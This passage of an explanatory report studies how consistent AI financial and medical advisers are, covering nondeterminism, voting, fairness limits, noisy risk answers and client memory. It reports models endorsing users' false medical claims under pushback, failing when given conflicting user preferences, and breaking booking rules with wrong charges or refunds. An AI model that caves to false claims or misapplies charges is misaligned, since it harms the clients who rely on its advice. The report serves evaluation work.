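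| Measure | Steady adviser | Erratic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs right | 80% | 99.97% |
| All five runs right | 80% | 33% |
| Two runs both right or both wrong | 100% | 68% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Reporting only the second row would make the erratic adviser look nearly perfect. But the steady adviser is not better for everyone, since twenty of its clients will get the wrong answer however often they ask. Its errors are easier to find because they recur, and the provider can then correct them or exclude such cases from the operating envelope.

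Estimates of outcome consistency from a few runs tend to be too high. If the true value is c, the average estimate from K runs is c + (1 − c)/K. With five runs, the erratic adviser would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and a system that tossed a coin would score 0.2 instead of 0. Testers can remove the bias by multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1.

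The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If 60% in stocks suits a client and the system recommends 10% on Monday and 100% on Tuesday, both answers are wrong, so the system counts as perfectly consistent. When a system recommends a number, tests should also compare the numbers directly.

A test of rewordings has to include repeated runs, or the tester will mistake run-to-run variation for sensitivity to wording. One workable design is to write each client's question in five wordings and run each wording five times. If the standard deviation of the stock share is 2 points among runs of one wording and 5 points among runs of different wordings, then, because variances add, the wording contributes √(25 − 4), or about 4.6 points. The tester should also spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, because a test run entirely at night on an idle server may not include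 the batch sizes that cause inconsistent answers during the day.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

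Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed users to set it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They changed the names and formats of the data the tools returned, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task they asked the model how confident it was. Another language model judged whether the system had broken any rules, such as by changing a booking without authorisation.

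Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in all the models, even though the uncorrected formula with five runs overstates it. The models chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and their use of tokens and computing time varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

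Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data arrived in a new format. Their scores varied much more when requests were paraphrased, and the latest models showed only modest progress. This is odd, because a failed tool seems like a bigger problem than a customer who says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The faults and format changes tested cover only some of those that occur in practice.

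Newer models did break noticeably fewer rules, and their stated confidence came noticeably closer to their actual success rate. But a model's average confidence can match its success rate even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Models got better at giving right answers higher confidence on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. The most frequent violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, a serious concern for anyone who lets a language model handle a client's money.

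The paraphrase results may understate the problem. The score divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the original ones and caps the result at 1. A system might answer 80 out of 100 cases correctly, then, after rewording, get all 20 of its failures right but 20 others wrong. Its accuracy would still be 80% and its score would be 1, although the outcome would have changed for 40 clients. A provider should therefore compare the answers case by case.

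τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so one task shifts accuracy by almost four points, and small differences between models mean little. The researchers also used only one arrangement of tools and instructions for each benchmark. They set the temperature to zero, so their figures may be too favourable to services that sample at a higher temperature.

They argue that reliability matters less when a person reviews the output before it takes effect. That fits a programmer who can run the code she is offered. A client who seeks advice because she cannot judge the matter herself is a much weaker safeguard, even though she formally makes the final decision.

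### Do small models repeat themselves better?

Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM, draw a much stronger conclusion about size. They gave five models three kinds of task: questions about the annual reports of three American banks, short client summaries with a required disclaimer, and database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of identical outputs.

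| Model | Where it ran | Bank reports, temperature 0 | Bank reports, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ollama, on a local machine | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's watsonx.ai cloud | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | watsonx.ai | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | watsonx.ai | 56% | 25% | 100% | 88% |
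| GPT-OSS-120B | watsonx.ai | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for Mistral's model, which the paper says has more than 40 billion. The paper concludes that variation in very large models is "an emergent property of model architecture" and that firms should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work.

Sixteen runs are enough to establish a difference between 100% and 12.5%. If the two models were equally repeatable and the runs independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million trials. The evidence for the smaller gaps is weaker. The 70-billion-parameter model matched on 12 runs of 16, and the same test gives a probability of about 10% when this is compared with a perfect score, which does not meet the paper's 5% threshold. A score of 16 out of 16 does not establish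 perfect repeatability either, since the paper's confidence interval extends down to 80.6%. Such figures can also vary widely with the number of simultaneous requests. At temperature 0.2, the smallest model gave identical answers to the bank questions on 56% of runs with one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% with sixteen.

However, the sample for a claim about size is five models, and only one of them has 120 billion parameters. That model differs from the others in more than size. OpenAI built it as a reasoning model that passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and both features can make output more sensitive to small numerical changes. It also scored 12.5% in five of its six conditions, including short database queries at temperature zero, and 31% in the sixth, database queries at temperature 0.2. These nearly uniform scores may be due to how the service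 ran the model.

The difference in serving systems is only a partial objection, because the 8-billion-parameter model ran on the same cloud as the three larger ones and its outputs still matched every time at temperature zero. But two models on one cloud may run with different batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, and the study does not isolate these factors.

Evidence from elsewhere counts more heavily against the claim. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers out of 1,000 from its 235-billion-parameter model after replacing the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by the developers of a widely used program for serving models, reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials from a model with 8 billion parameters. So a large model can be more consistent than a small one. Size may still matter indirectly, for example if larger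 models write longer answers. The IBM experiment does establish that services can differ enormously at the same temperature setting. A provider will only discover how consistent its intended service is by testing it.

The paper acknowledges that it measured repeatability and not correctness, yet it labels the two small models fully compliant for regulated tasks. A bank that followed this advice might get the same wrong credit decision every time. The argument that auditors need reproducible output is also weaker than it looks, because an auditor can find out what a client was told last year by reading the stored answer and the data behind it, which the paper's system records. Re-running the model helps explain an answer but is not the only way to prove what it was.

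### Remedies and their costs

Batch-invariant kernels address the numerical cause directly by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a normal kernel might split a sum of 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, or into some other number of pieces, depending on the load. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same piece size. If that size is 256, it splits the sum into three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232.

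Kernels that make outputs repeatable also slow the model down. When Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, they increased the time from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved kernel. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34% with two of the three kernel libraries it tested, and all of its trials then gave a single output. It still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A provider that rents its model through another company's interface cannot install such kernels. Even a provider that runs its own servers may get different results after changing the GPU or software version. A reworded question may also still get a different answer, because it is a different input.

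Selective verification would be cheaper: the service answers normally, then uses the slower kernels to recompute only the requests whose answers are likely to vary. The work of Fu and colleagues suggests how to select them, because a single run shows which tokens had close competitors. If the slower mode costs 34% more per request and the service recomputes one request in ten, the total cost rises by about 13%. Above one request in four, using the slower mode for everything would be cheaper. These figures are calculated, not measured. Any unstable request that the selection misses will stay unstable.

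Sorting the retrieved extracts takes almost no extra work. Khatchadourian and Franco sort first by relevance, then by section of the annual report, then by identification number, so that ties always break the same way. Their evidence that this helps is mixed. They attribute variation in earlier runs to retrieval order, but they report in an appendix that changing the order made no difference at temperature zero. Sorting cannot help if a reworded question retrieves different documents. To prevent this, the interface can build a standard search query from the client's record, such as "pension contribution limit, employee, age 45", instead of searching with the client's own words.

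Fixed output formats leave the model fewer choices. At temperature 0.2, four of the five models in the IBM experiment still wrote identical database queries every time, while their answers about bank reports matched on only 25% to 88% of runs. Database queries are also short, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

Rounding, one kind of fixed format, can make large differences between answers more common. Suppose two runs for the same client always differ by one percentage point, and the service rounds the percentage in stocks to the nearest ten. For about one client in ten, the two figures fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so the rounded answers differ by ten points. The average difference is still one point, but the share of clients whose answers differ by more than the five-point tolerance rises from zero to about 10%, and the requirement sheet allows fewer than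 5%.

Ordinary code should do the arithmetic, such as calculating the stock share, and the language model can extract the client's age, savings and retirement date from the conversation and explain the result. The calculation then no longer varies, but the model may still interpret "about thirty years" as 30 on one run and 28 on another, so the interface should show the client the extracted facts and ask her to confirm them. The provider has to write and maintain the formulas, and an error in a formula will affect every client it applies to.

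Once the client has confirmed her facts, the service can also store its recommendation and return it when she asks again, however she words the question. This is a simple way to avoid giving her contradictory advice. The provider must discard the stored answer when her facts, the market data or the rules change enough to alter the advice, or the service will keep repeating an answer that is no longer accurate.

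### What voting can and cannot do

Instead of relying on one run, the service can run the model five times and give the majority answer. Assume that the runs are independent and that there are only two possible answers. The majority is right if at least three runs are right, which has the probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If a single run is right with probability 0.80, the vote is right with probability 0.94, and outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.78. If a single run is right with probability 0.40, the vote lowers this to 0.32, but outcome consistency still rises, from 0.04 to 0.13, because the system is wrong more often.

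In a mixture of such cases, voting raises average accuracy as long as the easier kind makes up more than about 37% of the total, but clients with the harder cases are still worse off. An improvement in the average can hide this harm, so a provider should check how voting affects each group of cases before adopting it.

Voting also does little for near ties. If the model answers "pension" 52% of the time and "mortgage" 48%, the majority of five runs will be "pension" only 54% of the time, and two consultations with fresh votes will contradict each other about half the time. For a number such as a stock share, the service can take the median of the five answers. If the answers follow a normal distribution, this roughly halves the typical difference between two consultations. Either method requires about five times the computation, and neither helps if the runs are identical at temperature zero.

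Khatchadourian and Franco propose a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions, under which the system proceeds only if its runs agree. If all five runs must agree and each is right with probability 0.80, the system answers a third of the time, almost always correctly, and sends the rest to a human adviser. If each run is right with probability 0.40, it answers only 9% of the time, but 88% of those answers are wrong. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer on questions that the model tends to get wrong.

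### Does a fixed answer hide uncertainty?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to the aim of deterministic output. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that forcing it to give a single one hides how uncertain it is. It also hides rare failures, because a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand samples may never appear in a deterministic test. They would rather services keep the distribution of answers and their meaning to the user stable than reproduce each output bit for bit.

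A model that splits 52% to 48% between "pension" and "mortgage" would recommend the pension every time at temperature zero, so a tester who saw only that output would think the case was clear. Testers should therefore sample many answers and vary the wording, even if clients will only see one fixed answer.

When two options are nearly equal, clients are better served by a stable recommendation and a plain statement that the choice is close than by random answers. A client who asks once sees one recommendation, whether or not it was picked at random, and learns nothing about the alternatives. If she asks twice and gets opposite advice, she learns that something is wrong, but not whether the choice is close or the system is faulty.

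The two aims are compatible in practice. LMSYS lets the user set a seed for each request, so a sampled answer repeats exactly even above temperature zero. An advisory service could run each question with five fixed seeds on batch-invariant kernels. The same input would then always produce the same five answers and the same majority. If the answers split three to two, the service could mention the alternative or consult a human adviser.

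The split measures how much the model's answers vary, not how likely they are to be wrong. The steady adviser would produce a five-to-none split on all 100 cases, including the 20 it gets wrong. To estimate how often the recommendations are wrong, the provider has to compare them with advice it knows to be suitable.

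## When should similar clients get different advice?

The consistency test on the requirement sheet keeps every detail about the client the same in both runs. Real clients always differ from one another, and one client's circumstances and answers change between visits. A tester therefore has to decide which differences should change the advice, and by roughly how much, before calling any result inconsistent. An adviser that recommended 60% in stocks to everyone would always be consistent, but it would give the same advice to a client six years from retirement as to one thirty years from it.

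### Setting a limit on the difference

The standard formal version of "treat similar people similarly" comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. For any two people x and y, it requires that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) is the system's output for person x, D is the distance between two outputs, and d is the distance between two people for the task in question. The distance between the advice two people receive must not exceed the distance between the people.

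For the retirement-savings adviser, both distances can be measured in percentage points of stock share. Suppose the provider allows a difference of one point for each year between two clients' ages, ten points for each level between their answers to a four-level risk question, and nothing for gender. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds a small constant tolerance to the limit, which could be the five points already on the requirement sheet. Two clients who differ only in being 45 and 50 may then receive stock shares up to ten points apart, and two who differ only in gender may receive shares up to five points apart.

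These numbers are illustrative. No calculation can supply the right ones, because they express a view about how much age or a stated attitude should count. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it in many cases, because the vendor has its own interests. A panel of experts could score a small sample of pairs, but this cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

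Gender is a difficult case. Women live longer on average, so someone might argue that they need a different portfolio. A provider that rejects this argument has to set the distance between clients who differ only in gender to zero and test that they get the same advice. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice. They took the requests that did not reveal the writer's gender, added labels such as "I am a man", and sent them to GPT-5.2. The model recommended a higher share in diversified stock funds when the same request had a man's label than when it had a woman's. Race labels made essentially no difference.

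The labels explained about a third of the gap between men and women, and differences in what they wrote explained the rest. Whether that second part is a fault depends on the content. A lower stock share may be right for a woman who mentions a large expense next year, but it is not right for one who only phrases her request more hesitantly.

The condition leaves two problems unsolved. It sets only an upper limit on how much advice can differ between clients, so giving everyone the same advice satisfies it, as Dwork and colleagues point out. They address this by choosing the system that best serves the vendor's purpose from those that satisfy the condition. The condition also compares probabilities of outcomes, so a system that recommended a stock share of 20% or 80% at random to every client would pass. A provider therefore still needs the repeated-run test, along with a minimum response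 to differences between clients, such as a drop of at least ten points in the stock share when the time until retirement falls from thirty years to six.

### The same person asked twice

A client's stated attitude to risk is harder to handle than age or gender because it is relevant but often changes. Bakshi and colleagues built an audit to examine this problem using real survey answers. The American Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009, and both times asked which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered twice, 41% chose a different statement the second time, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

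The researchers sampled 800 of these households, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets, and wrote two profiles of each. The two profiles gave the same age, education, income, net worth and financial assets from 2007, and differed only in the risk answer. Seven language models from five providers then recommended a stock share for each profile. The table gives the average change in that share, in percentage points.

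| Model | Risk answer from 2007 or 2009, all households | Only households whose answer changed | Identical prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

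The swing, shown in the first column of figures, is far larger than the values in the last column, so sampling and batch effects explain little of it. Depending on the model, the recommended stock share moved by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of households. A provider that tested only with fixed profiles would not notice these shifts, because the risk answer in a fixed profile never changes.

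The result held up under several checks. Three rewordings of the prompt changed a model's swing by at most 2.5 points, and setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews and may have changed some people's attitudes. But the swings were similar, from 11.2 to 17.7 points, in a test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

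Clients under 40 had an average swing of 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly when they did. At the highest rating on a scale from 0 to 10, the models recommended about 85% in stocks to clients under 40 but only 55% to those aged 60 and over, so advice to older clients can vary less. Poorer households also had larger swings, but age, income and education accounted for most of that gap.

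The models moved their advice by an average of 19.5 to 28.5 points per level of the risk question. Every model's average exceeds the illustrative limit of ten points per level plus a tolerance of five. With a limit of 25 points per level and the same tolerance, every model would pass on average. The audit measures how far the advice moves, but whether a model passes depends on the limit the provider chooses.

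### How much of the movement is excessive?

Advice should change somewhat with a client's answer about risk, because attitude to risk should affect the advice and the answer carries some information about that attitude. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much change is justified with classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with noisy questionnaires. They treat the answer x as the client's true attitude t plus random noise. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude, and they estimate it using the correlation of 0.47. The client's other facts, such as age and wealth, predict a share R² = 0.21 of the variation.

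Let m be the answer that the other facts would lead one to expect. The best linear estimate of the client's attitude starts at m and goes part of the way towards her actual answer:

estimate of t = m + λ(x − m), where

λ = (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

The denominator is the variation in answers that the other facts cannot predict, and the numerator is the part of that variation that comes from real attitude. About a third of the gap between a client's answer and the level predicted from her other facts therefore reflects her real attitude, and the rest is noise. If those facts predict level 2 and she chooses level 3, her estimated attitude is 2.33. An adviser that would move the stock share by 27 points for a one-level difference in true attitude should move it by about nine when only the answer differs by one level.

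On this basis, the researchers calculate that the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as they should have been. The word "excessive" depends on five assumptions:

1. The answer is true attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
2. The noise is also unrelated to the client's other facts.
3. The advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
4. The retest correlation measures reliability, which means that people's true attitudes stayed the same between the interviews.
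5. The model's response when told that the answer is very reliable is its full response to attitude, with no discount left in it.

The fourth assumption affects the size of the excess most. If some people really did become more cautious or bolder, the true reliability is higher than 0.47 and the advice should move more. With the Basel–Berlin figure of 0.57, the swings are 1.8 to 2.4 times too large. At 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, six models' swings are still 1.3 to 1.5 times too large, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's are compatible with the benchmark.

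To test the fifth assumption, the researchers told the models that answers to the question were very reliable. A model that had been discounting the answer should then have reacted more strongly. Five models hardly changed. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted 89% as strongly as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reacted 77% as strongly. A model that fully discounted the answer would have reacted 33% as strongly. This is reasonable evidence that the models discount too little, but not proof, since a model might ignore the note and keep discounting.

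As the provider collects more facts that predict attitude, R² rises and the formula gives the client's own answer less weight. If R² reached 0.47, λ would be zero and her answer would not count at all. Reducing the weight of her answer makes sense if the aim is to estimate her attitude, but less sense if she believes she is telling the adviser what to do.

### Advice that ignores relevant facts

An adviser can also react too little to differences between clients. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) uses the term "heuristic collapse" for advice that seems to draw on a client's whole profile but depends on one or two inputs. Ross and Lo generated 1,000 artificial clients whose age, income, savings, debt and other characteristics varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for each client from a menu of 20 products.

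For each asset class, the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocation from the client's characteristics, and measured what share each characteristic contributed to the prediction. They then added up the squares of these shares, which gives a score of 0.1 if ten characteristics contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, where stated risk tolerance had an 88% share. The share for risk tolerance was between 54% and 69% in the three GPT-5.4 models, and income contributed little in most of the models.

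Web search did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o had to search before answering, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% in its cash recommendations, but only from 88% to 81% in its stock recommendations. The weight rose from 54% to 63% in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock recommendations. Searching also made different clients' portfolios more alike in all three GPT-5.4 models, perhaps because the searches led the models to the same popular products.

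Ross and Lo had no human advisers build portfolios for the same clients, so nobody knows how much weight a good adviser would give to risk tolerance. They claim only that no single input should come close to determining the recommendation. By that standard, GPT-4o's 88% is hard to defend, while 54% is debatable. The shares could also differ among real clients, whose age, income and savings tend to be correlated.

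The same decision rule can produce both heuristic collapse and excessive swings, though they look like opposites. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models 100 household profiles, each at every possible risk rating from 0 to 10. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth. A rule that follows the rating this closely will produce heuristic collapse when different clients give the same rating, and an excessive swing when one client's rating changes.

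A provider should therefore report the swing together with the spread, which is the standard deviation of the advice across different people. If a change to the system halves both, the advice varies less between clients but is no more stable relative to the differences between them. In the audit, the swing was 0.43 to 0.52 times the spread. This ratio can mislead because the spread also includes variation for bad reasons, such as gender, so tests that change one relevant fact at a time are still necessary.

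### Patients who describe themselves differently

In medical triage, doctors can judge the same cases as the models, a comparison the financial studies lack. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote patients' descriptions of their problems. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, excluding cases where it might matter medically. Others made the patient sound more emotional or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

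On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of decisions and the physicians in 90.5%, judged against the majority vote of three physicians. When the patient used more colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but lost no more than 3.6 points under any rewriting, while DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every kind. Changes in tone generally reduced accuracy more than changes in gender.

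Tone may be medically relevant, since a frightened patient can be sicker than a calm one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewriting. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this is little evidence of how tone affects them, because the researchers had selected cases in which their majority decision didn't change.

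The five models are old by now, and newer ones may do better, but the method of deciding what is irrelevant should stay useful for longer. A tester can ask experts to judge both versions of each case, with no expert seeing both, and require the system's advice to stay the same only where the experts' judgments do. This decides case by case whether tone should matter. A financial provider could do the same with qualified advisers.

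### When new evidence arrives in a conversation

In a conversation, clients reveal facts one at a time, and the advice should change when an important one appears. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using conversations between emergency nurses and patients. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, assigned one of five urgency levels after the first four turns and at four later points. The score measures agreement with the correct level and penalises large errors more heavily. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

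The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record. They did worse with 425 simulated conversations and hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the scores recovered once the models reached it. This suggests that the models rely on the complaint wherever it appears.

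Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could pick out warning signs from the later turns, so the models had not simply missed the later evidence. Yet the four models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on. On 50 of the conversations, the researchers let models and clinicians choose when to decide. Three clinicians tended to wait for more information and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. This gap is very large, but the conversations were simulated, so its exact size may not carry over to a real emergency department.

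These models would score highly for consistency on a test that only counted changes between turns. The retirement adviser needs a test in which the client mentions, late in the conversation, that she must repay a large loan next year. The recommended stock share should then fall by about as much as it would have if she had mentioned it at the start.

Advice can also drift when nothing relevant has changed. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models gradually depart from the user's original goals, but that this levels off and reminders reduce it. Forgetting may not be the main cause. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which tested seven models on research planning, found that models can restate a constraint correctly and still break it. If a client says that she must keep €10,000 available at all times, ordinary code can check every recommendation against that requirement, and the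 service should not rely on reminding the model.

### When the client disagrees

A new fact may justify changing advice, but disagreement alone does not. Many tests fail to separate the two. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that if a simulated patient reveals the case bit by bit while pushing back, nobody can tell whether the model is responding to the evidence or to the pressure.

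*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having the user assert something false. It tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it was part of the initial question. When the user made the claim only after the model had answered correctly, the models gave in 7.0% of the time. The comparison between these rates is less certain than the second rate, because they cover different sets of trials and an earlier study found the opposite order.

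That rate varied from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, which might have favoured it, although its grades agreed closely with those of human raters. Users who claimed to be physicians had 2.6 times the odds of success that laypeople had. After the model had answered, citing a fabricated source made a user less persuasive, perhaps because it led the model to scrutinise the claim. Even with the verified answer in their instructions, the models gave in 6.3% of the time.

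Rates like these depend heavily on the questions. Ping and colleagues found more variation between questions than between models. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models accepted false medical claims up to 100% of the time. A provider therefore learns more from testing models on the kinds of questions it handles than from a published ranking.

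In finance, a user's stated preferences may mislead models more than open disagreement does. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial tasks that involved using tools. Performance fell only slightly or moderately when the user contradicted the right answer, but most models failed when they received information about the user's preferences that conflicted with it. A client's preferences can affect which fund she should buy, but not what the fund costs. A tester can add "I prefer low-cost funds" to a question about an expensive fund's charges and check that the model still reports them correctly.

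### When the client returns

A service with no memory of a returning client may contradict what it told her last month. Memory helps with this. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), users' satisfaction rose over a series of sessions with a system that remembered their preferences. But memory also preserves errors, and a wrong entry can affect every later recommendation.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal assistants had stored about their users. When the assistants stored a proposal that the user had never responded to, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. When a user revised a value, one assistant kept the outdated version in 27% to 47% of cases. The other preserved the limits on a proposal, such as the occasion it applied to, only 4% to 11% of the time.

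For the retirement adviser, such an error could start when the service suggests that the client might retire at 62 and she moves on without replying. The service's memory then records that she plans to retire at 62. A year later, the service recommends fewer stocks because the recorded age leaves her less time before retirement, and she has no way of knowing why.

Users of companion chatbots, which are built for personal conversation, similarly described in interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) how the system went on using information after their circumstances had changed. Many tests of memory would not detect this because they treat information about the user as fixed, as Myakala, Agrawal and Manche complain in *BeliefShift* (2026). *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) has a more useful design, in which each simulated user goes through 99 sessions over four months and five of the user's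 preferences change along the way. A provider can copy this with a client who marries or changes her mind about risk, then check whether later advice uses the new facts and leaves everything else unchanged.

The corresponding remedy is dated client memory, in which each entry records the value, the date, the source (the client's own statement, the system's inference or an unanswered proposal) and any limits on its use. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot, recommends letting users inspect and edit such entries, and says that a correction must also reach the summaries and search records derived from the old entry. Otherwise a client could correct her retirement age and the service would keep using a summary that contains the old one.

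### Remedies and their side effects

Bakshi and colleagues tested three ways of steadying the advice and proposed others. The table also includes dated memory. The results for the warning and the clarifying question come from the same 200 American households. The result for the three extra questions comes from the 171 people in Basel and Berlin, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

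| Remedy | Effect on the unwanted swing | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in the prompt that the risk answer is noisy | tested: down from 33.5 to 17.8 points after a one-level change | the response to a real change also falls by about half |
| Three extra questions about investing | tested: down by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six of the seven models | average stock share falls by 5.8 to 12.1 points |
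| The average of several questions about attitude to risk | not tested | a longer questionnaire |
| A fixed discount in ordinary code | not tested | the response to a real change also falls |
| Dated client memory | not tested | old or wrong entries may persist |
| One clarifying question | tested: down from 33.5 to 1.9 points after a one-level change | the client has to give a clear answer |

After the warning that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again, most models relied less on the client's answer and more on the client's age. They also moved their recommendations for all clients towards a middling portfolio. For clients who said they were unwilling to take any risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%, while for those at the two boldest levels it fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The reliability formula would instead move each client's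 recommendation towards what that client's own facts predict, and would change the average recommendation by only about two percentage points.

The extra questions didn't help because they were about specific products, such as a growth fund or government bonds. They made the advice more cautious and more uniform, reducing both the swing and the spread. Several questions that measure the same attitude should work better. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three equally good questions with a reliability of 0.47 each have a combined reliability of 3 × 0.47/(1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73. With the same facts about the client, λ then rises from 0.33 to about 0.60. Because the combined answers would contain less noise, the adviser could follow the client's stated attitude more closely than a single answer justifies.

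Averaging a returning client's past answers uses the same principle and takes no extra time for her. But the average is slow to reflect real changes. If she has chosen level 2 three times and now chooses level 1, it falls only to 1.75.

A fixed rule in ordinary code can apply the discount more predictably than a warning can. The code estimates the client's attitude and passes the result to the next step, so the provider can check the calculation and explain it to her. But rules can create a different inconsistency. If the code caps the stock share at 60% below the age of 50 and at 40% from 50 onwards, two clients born a week apart may be advised to hold stock shares that differ by 20 percentage points. This breaks the similarity condition, even though each client gets the same answer every time she asks. A cap that falls by two percentage points a year would avoid the jump.

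None of these methods can distinguish a mistaken answer from a change of mind. The service receives the same profile and the same new answer in both cases, so any discount that reduces its response to a mistake also reduces its response to a change of mind. The service needs more information from the client to distinguish the two.

The researchers tested this with 200 of the households. Each profile showed the client's earlier answer and a new answer one level away. The adviser asked whether the difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. When the client replied that she had misread the statements, the advice differed by 1.9 points from the advice given to a client with an unchanged answer, compared with 33.5 points when the adviser didn't ask. When she said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly more than it did without the question. Putting the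 question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

This is a best case because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and every reply was clear. A real client may say "I'm not sure, things just feel riskier now", which does not settle the matter. The remedy also requires a reliable memory of an earlier answer for comparison. For a new client, the service could instead ask about any conflict between her answers, such as wanting high returns but refusing all risk. When important facts are missing, the problem becomes one of resilience.

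Asking slightly inconveniences clients whose answers have not changed, so the service should ask only when an answer differs enough to change the advice. If the client's reply doesn't settle the matter, the service can keep the earlier recommendation for now, say so, and arrange to ask again. The provider decides separately how often advice may change.

### When steadier advice overrides the client

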